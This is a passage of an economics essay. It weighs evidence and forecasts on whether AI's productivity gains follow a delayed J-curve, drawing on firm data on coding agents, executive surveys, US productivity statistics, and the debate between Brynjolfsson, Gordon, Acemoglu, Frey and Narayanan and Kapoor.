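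They also do not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasts or when a firm breaks even. The surveys of AI use ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and cover machine vision, forecasting and predictive maintenance. A factory has to build these tools into its production process, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

### Generative AI at work

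Software companies were among the first to use generative AI heavily. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They separate coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision.

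Assistants had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and code submissions by 23 per cent. But Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that firms completed. They can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent from agents. They also found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

The extra code got held up in review. At most software companies a colleague must check new code before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed changes.

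This resembles the first factory motors, which improved one part of production and left the rest unchanged. It fits the idea that firms must reorganise before they benefit, but it isn't yet a J-curve, because finished output did not fall and a queue of unreviewed code is not hidden capital. Redesigning the review process would be the kind of investment the model describes, but it is unknown whether output would then rise by close to 30 per cent.

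Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, 89 per cent of executives reported that it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average reported effect was a gain of 0.29 per cent. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, and the executives' past forecasts of their own sales and employment had been fairly accurate.

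That average is approximate. Executives chose between five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" effect as 2.5 per cent and a "large" one as 7.5 per cent. An executive who thought AI had added half a per cent might well have answered "no impact". But the survey is evidence against a large early dip across the economy, because in all four countries the executives who reported an effect tended to report gains. The most likely reason is that few firms had changed much. The executives themselves used AI for an hour and a half a week on average.

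They expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent on average and by about 2.3 per cent in the United States, though 60 per cent expected no effect. A separate survey of nearly 750 executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), is more positive. It found gains in labour productivity that executives expected to strengthen during 2026. The two surveys are compatible, since the average can be positive when most firms see no change.

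### Did a harvest begin in 2025?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI's productivity gains had started to appear in national statistics. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025 and suggested that a "harvest" phase was beginning, in which earlier investment in AI pays off. The official full-year figure, published later, was lower. Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the claim, because he has a stake in an AI consultancy.

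Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a reprint of an official release, gives growth in average labour productivity between 2024 and 2025 as 2.2 per cent. A later release, which appears in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, gives 2.1 per cent. Brynjolfsson's number is closer to growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, but statisticians revised that down as well:

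| US labour productivity growth | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average over 2024 average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 alone, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | – |

The latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI's economic gains had begun to arrive in 2025, productivity growth should have picked up as more firms used AI, but it stayed at about 2 per cent. This is well above the 1.3 per cent of 2005–2016 but slightly below the 2.2 per cent that the Bureau reported in March 2026 as the average for the current business cycle, which began before the pandemic.

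Productivity growth in a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for that quarter, but growth over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, although productivity was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

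The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve, similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

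The surveyed executives' estimate of a 0.29 per cent gain from AI over three years works out to about 0.1 percentage points a year. Productivity growth has risen by about 0.8 points since 2005–2016, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of the improvement. The executives may be underestimating the gain, and the survey leaves out new firms, but their estimate would have to be far too low for AI to be the main cause.

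Labour productivity is a poor test of the harvest claim because it also rises when firms build data centres or temporarily work their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that removes estimated changes in how intensively firms use their workers and capital. A lasting gain from AI should show up there as well as in output per hour. But the series leaves hidden investment out of output, so it still contains the J-curve error.

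### Which phase does the model imply?

Under the error formula, official statistics understate productivity growth when hidden investment in AI is growing faster than the stock of hidden capital. Nobody measures that investment directly, but Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has climbed sharply and will probably rise further. If training and reorganisation are growing with it, the United States is still in the early part of the J-curve, and true productivity growth is higher than the official 2.1 per cent.

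This inference from the model is weakest in assuming that the two kinds of spending move together. A few technology companies pay for most of the data centres, but most of the retraining and redesign has to happen in the firms that use AI. The survey of executives suggests that many of those firms have barely started. If so, the hidden investment may still be small, along with the error it causes.

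The J-curve model gives little support to the idea that AI has already turned the productivity statistics upwards. In the model, that upturn comes only once investment slows, and AI investment has not slowed. Brynjolfsson could still be right that some early projects are producing returns, since hidden capital can yield output while firms are building more of it. Some of the recent growth might also be a return on software that firms installed in the 2010s rather than on AI.

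## How forecasters use the J-curve, and what critics answer

Forecasters have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the history of delayed gains. Some expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Others, including Brynjolfsson, think most of the wait is over and a boom has begun or will soon begin.

### The gradualist case

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow steps as earlier technologies. They don't mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

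Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank conference, set out four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. Each step has its own speed limit. A model can pass the bar exam without being much use to lawyers, because their work differs from answering exam questions. Better models do little to speed up the last step. Narayanan's historical example of that step is the electrification of factories.

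According to the slides, about 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people are a quarter more productive in the hours when they use AI. At that rate, they would have to use AI for a fifth of all working hours before the gain reached 5 per cent.

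In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI launched "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But the example also counts against them, because they report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This change to the product raised use more than a year of learning by users had.

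Neither the guide nor the slides mention the J-curve. The guide credits the classic theory of how innovations spread and recent work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the same history as the J-curve, but their argument does not depend on the curve. They hold that the gains come late because people are slow to put AI to use, whereas the J-curve concerns what is missing from the statistics once firms have started to invest.

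The J-curve can conflict with the view that AI is changing the economy slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose views are discussed in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, gives average GDP growth so far as one reason for accepting that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But if a large J-curve is under way, GDP growth is a poor guide to how much firms are changing. A gradualist can't consistently cite weak statistics as evidence of slow change while also arguing that the statistics hide a great deal of change.

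The J-curve is more popular with people who expect economic gains from AI soon. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas suggests that the economy may be on the falling part of a J-curve, and that reorganisation, training and better tools will reveal the gains "sooner than later".

### Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that labour productivity in US private non-farm business will grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon expects the slow growth of recent decades to continue, and pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. The terms appear in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* by Andrew McAfee, who founded an AI consultancy with Brynjolfsson and Rock. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an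 AI productivity boom* (2025) reports stakes of $400.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth has averaged about 2.2 per cent a year since the decade began, which adds up to 14.3 points over the six and a half years to the third quarter of 2026, ignoring compounding. He needs 17.55 points over the full nine and three-quarter years. That leaves 3.25 points to gain in three and a quarter years, so growth of just over 1 per cent a year would be enough. Gordon can win only if growth falls below even the pace of the 2010s, which Gordon and Sayed (2024) call the slowest decade in recorded US history, or if statisticians revise the figures down. Even so, forecasters in Metaculus' *Long Bets series* gave Brynjolfsson only a 66 per cent chance in August 2026, though just 14 people had made a forecast.

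Gordon losing the bet would not show that AI caused the growth, because his own later research suggests he could lose even if AI contributed nothing. Gordon and Sayed argue that growth in the 2010s was low partly because firms had cut staff deeply in the recession and then had to rehire. They estimate that without this effect, productivity would have grown by 1.9 per cent a year, which is above the bet's threshold.

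In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) looks for AI's contribution by comparing sectors. He compares the share of firms in each sector that use AI with the change in that sector's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Sectors where more firms use AI tended to improve more, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles if he leaves out retail, which improved a lot with little AI, though he admits that doing so is "thin statistical ice". He also suggests that the faster growth may have come from Americans changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates when it began.

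Rock also expects Brynjolfsson to win, but he told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s. He thinks generative AI is too new to have had a visible effect. If he is right, the "harvest" that Brynjolfsson sees comes from an earlier technology, and we can infer little from it about what chatbots and agents will add.

### Acemoglu's objection: small, not late

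The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that there is a large gain to wait for. His 2024 forecast multiplies four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
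| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

With Acemoglu's inputs, AI could affect a fifth of the economy but would be profitable to use in only 23 per cent of that fifth, or 4.6 per cent of GDP. It would save 27 per cent of labour costs there, and labour accounts for a little over half of the value. The resulting gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent after ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to detect in national statistics.

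Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's, though no single assumption of theirs is extreme, because the differences between their inputs and his multiply. The largest difference is in how much of the economy AI can affect, which accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If Acemoglu changed only that input to match theirs, his forecast would rise to 2 per cent.

The best reply to Acemoglu is that his inputs are based on the AI of 2024. The first two depend on what AI can do and what it costs, and both have changed a great deal since. In a newer paper on the website of the AI company Anthropic, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues treat the inputs as unknown and set out three scenarios for the six years to 2030. TFP rises by 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. Even the modest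 gain over six years is slightly larger than the one Acemoglu expected over ten.

The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, argue that generative AI is also an "invention of a method of invention", like the microscope, because it makes research more efficient. Faster research could raise productivity in ways the formula doesn't count.

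Survey evidence so far is closer to Acemoglu. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed put AI's past contribution at about 0.1 points a year. The gain that they expected over the next three years, 1.4 per cent, comes to nearly 0.5 points a year and is much closer to Aghion and Bunel. (The comparison is rough, since executives reported sales per employee and the formula gives TFP.)

The J-curve cannot settle this dispute, because a small gain could also follow a J-curve. Anyone who answers Acemoglu by saying that the benefits are still hidden needs separate evidence that they are large.

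### Frey's verification bottleneck

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) gives a different reason to expect little from AI. He points out that computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and that people could mostly trust the results. A spreadsheet could contain bad data, but its arithmetic was correct. Generative AI produces the writing or code itself and can make mistakes that look right, so someone with the expertise to do the work must check it. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations that the opposing lawyers had found first.

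Frey calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax". Suppose a report takes ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and an expert needs five more to check it, the firm saves four hours. If checking takes nine hours, it saves nothing. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 per cent, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer with AI tools. Support answers are standardised and easy to judge, while the programmers had to review and correct code in large projects of their own.

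The need to check AI's work is a serious challenge to the J-curve. A firm pays for retraining once and benefits for years, but it pays for checking every time it uses AI. If that cost is permanent, it would reduce the eventual gain as well as delay it. Frey adds that firms may make the problem worse by hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts, who would have become the experts able to check the work later.

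But checking can come to take less work. The trial with programmers tested tools from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The queue of unreviewed code that Chen and Stratton found is better evidence for Frey. Even there, firms can write automatic tests, reserve human review for risky changes, or use AI to find errors. Frey himself asks for audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards of care. These are all complementary investments, so part of his bottleneck is an implementation lag. The rest depends on how much checking remains after firms make these investments, which will differ greatly between fields such as software and law.

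### The argument for a shorter lag

Computers took about fifteen years to show up in the productivity data and electric motors took longer, but Stephen Messer, who runs the AI company Collective[i], expects AI to take five to eight. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, bases this partly on his own customers, who he reports can now fix a failed AI project in weeks instead of years. This is weak evidence because he sells the product in question and gives no figures for those repairs, but there are better arguments for his conclusion.

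One objection is that AI needs less new equipment than electric motors did, because most office workers already have a computer. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 per cent of US employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent two years earlier, and estimates that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this early use shows curiosity, and that the slow process of changing how people work has hardly begun.

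The stronger argument, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve "their own deployment bottlenecks". An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can already write the software that connects two old databases, and it could draft new procedures or train staff to follow them.

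How much this shortens the lag depends on what agents cannot do. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise around AI, six for technical work and training and four for approvals, contracts and persuading people to accept new roles. If agents do the first part four times as fast, the total falls to five and a half years, within Messer's range. Even if they do it instantly, the reorganisation still takes four years. Charles Jones makes a similar point about the whole economy, where the tasks that AI cannot speed up may limit growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains this with the space shuttle Challenger, which one brittle rubber seal destroyed, however good the other parts were.

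There is good evidence that agents can do long stretches of technical work. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected in their newsletter that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that simple operating systems are common student projects. Though they are gradualists, they accepted that the experiment adds to mounting evidence that agents can make progress on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

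There is much less evidence that companies have turned this ability into results. Nicholas Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90 per cent of companies use AI and 6 per cent see results, and blames the way companies organise themselves. Also in October 2026, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quoted the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found no payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. These findings depend heavily on what counts as a result, and companies that began using agents in 2026 have had little time to reorganise. The findings don't support the idea that agents have already removed the lag, though they don't prove that it will be long.

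The lag will probably vary by industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training.

If agents do make reorganisation cheap, the J-curve should become shallower as well as shorter. A firm that reorganises for a tenth of the cost has a tenth as much uncounted investment, so less would be missing from official figures.

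### Slow adoption does not mean slow AI progress

The gradualists reject the inference, which some people draw, that weak productivity figures are a sign that AI itself is stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeat that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine the pace.

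Narayanan thinks adoption affects capabilities to some extent. He argues in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as driverless cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference from AI 2027, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence largely in isolation. The argument is plausible for surgery or driving, where real-world mistakes can do serious harm. It is weaker for software and AI research, because developers can test much of that work on their own computers. Adoption has also been fastest in software, so the industry that builds AI is among the least affected by the lags that hold back hospitals.

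In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can use AI to treat patients, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's network needs none of them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares, so accepting the first argument is not a reason to accept the second. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, grants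 that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It still rejects the label "normal", on the grounds that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### A lag of no stated length

A forecaster who promises gains after a delay, without saying how long, can't be proved wrong, because weak figures can be explained as part of the delay and strong ones as its end. Syverson comes close to this position. He points out that official figures understated the effect of some earlier technologies for well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth would not show that AI is having no effect. He is right, but this also means slow growth is not evidence for the J-curve.

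His comparison of sectors has the same weakness. If sectors that use more AI grow faster, one can say the gains have arrived, and if they grow more slowly, one can say they are still investing. The comparison would test the J-curve only if someone said in advance which sectors should already be past the dip.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also open to the charge. They describe their thesis as "almost tautological". When the AI 2027 team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They did make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both concern what AI can do, so they do not test how fast the economy will change.

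Others have been more exact. To his credit, Brynjolfsson's bet has a number and a date, but it tests his forecast better than it tests the J-curve, because if he lost, a defender of the curve could still say that the lag was longer than expected. Frey gives a benchmark, growth of roughly 3 per cent a year as in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but no date.

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues concern AI alone. The MIT Stone Center converts them into extra TFP growth of 0.12 (modest), 0.51 (substantial) or 2.10 (extreme) percentage points a year until 2030. The modest gain would not be detectable in the official figures. The substantial one might not be either, because hidden investment in computers and software lowered measured TFP growth by 0.57 points a year between 1995 and 2004, and an error of that size from AI would cancel the whole gain. Only the extreme scenario would be easy to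 detect. If official TFP growth has not risen by 2030, that will be strong evidence against the extreme scenario but will not distinguish between the other two. To do that, economists would have to measure directly what firms spend on retraining and reorganisation, as Bijnens and colleagues did in Belgium, and check whether the firms that spent the most later became more productive than the others.
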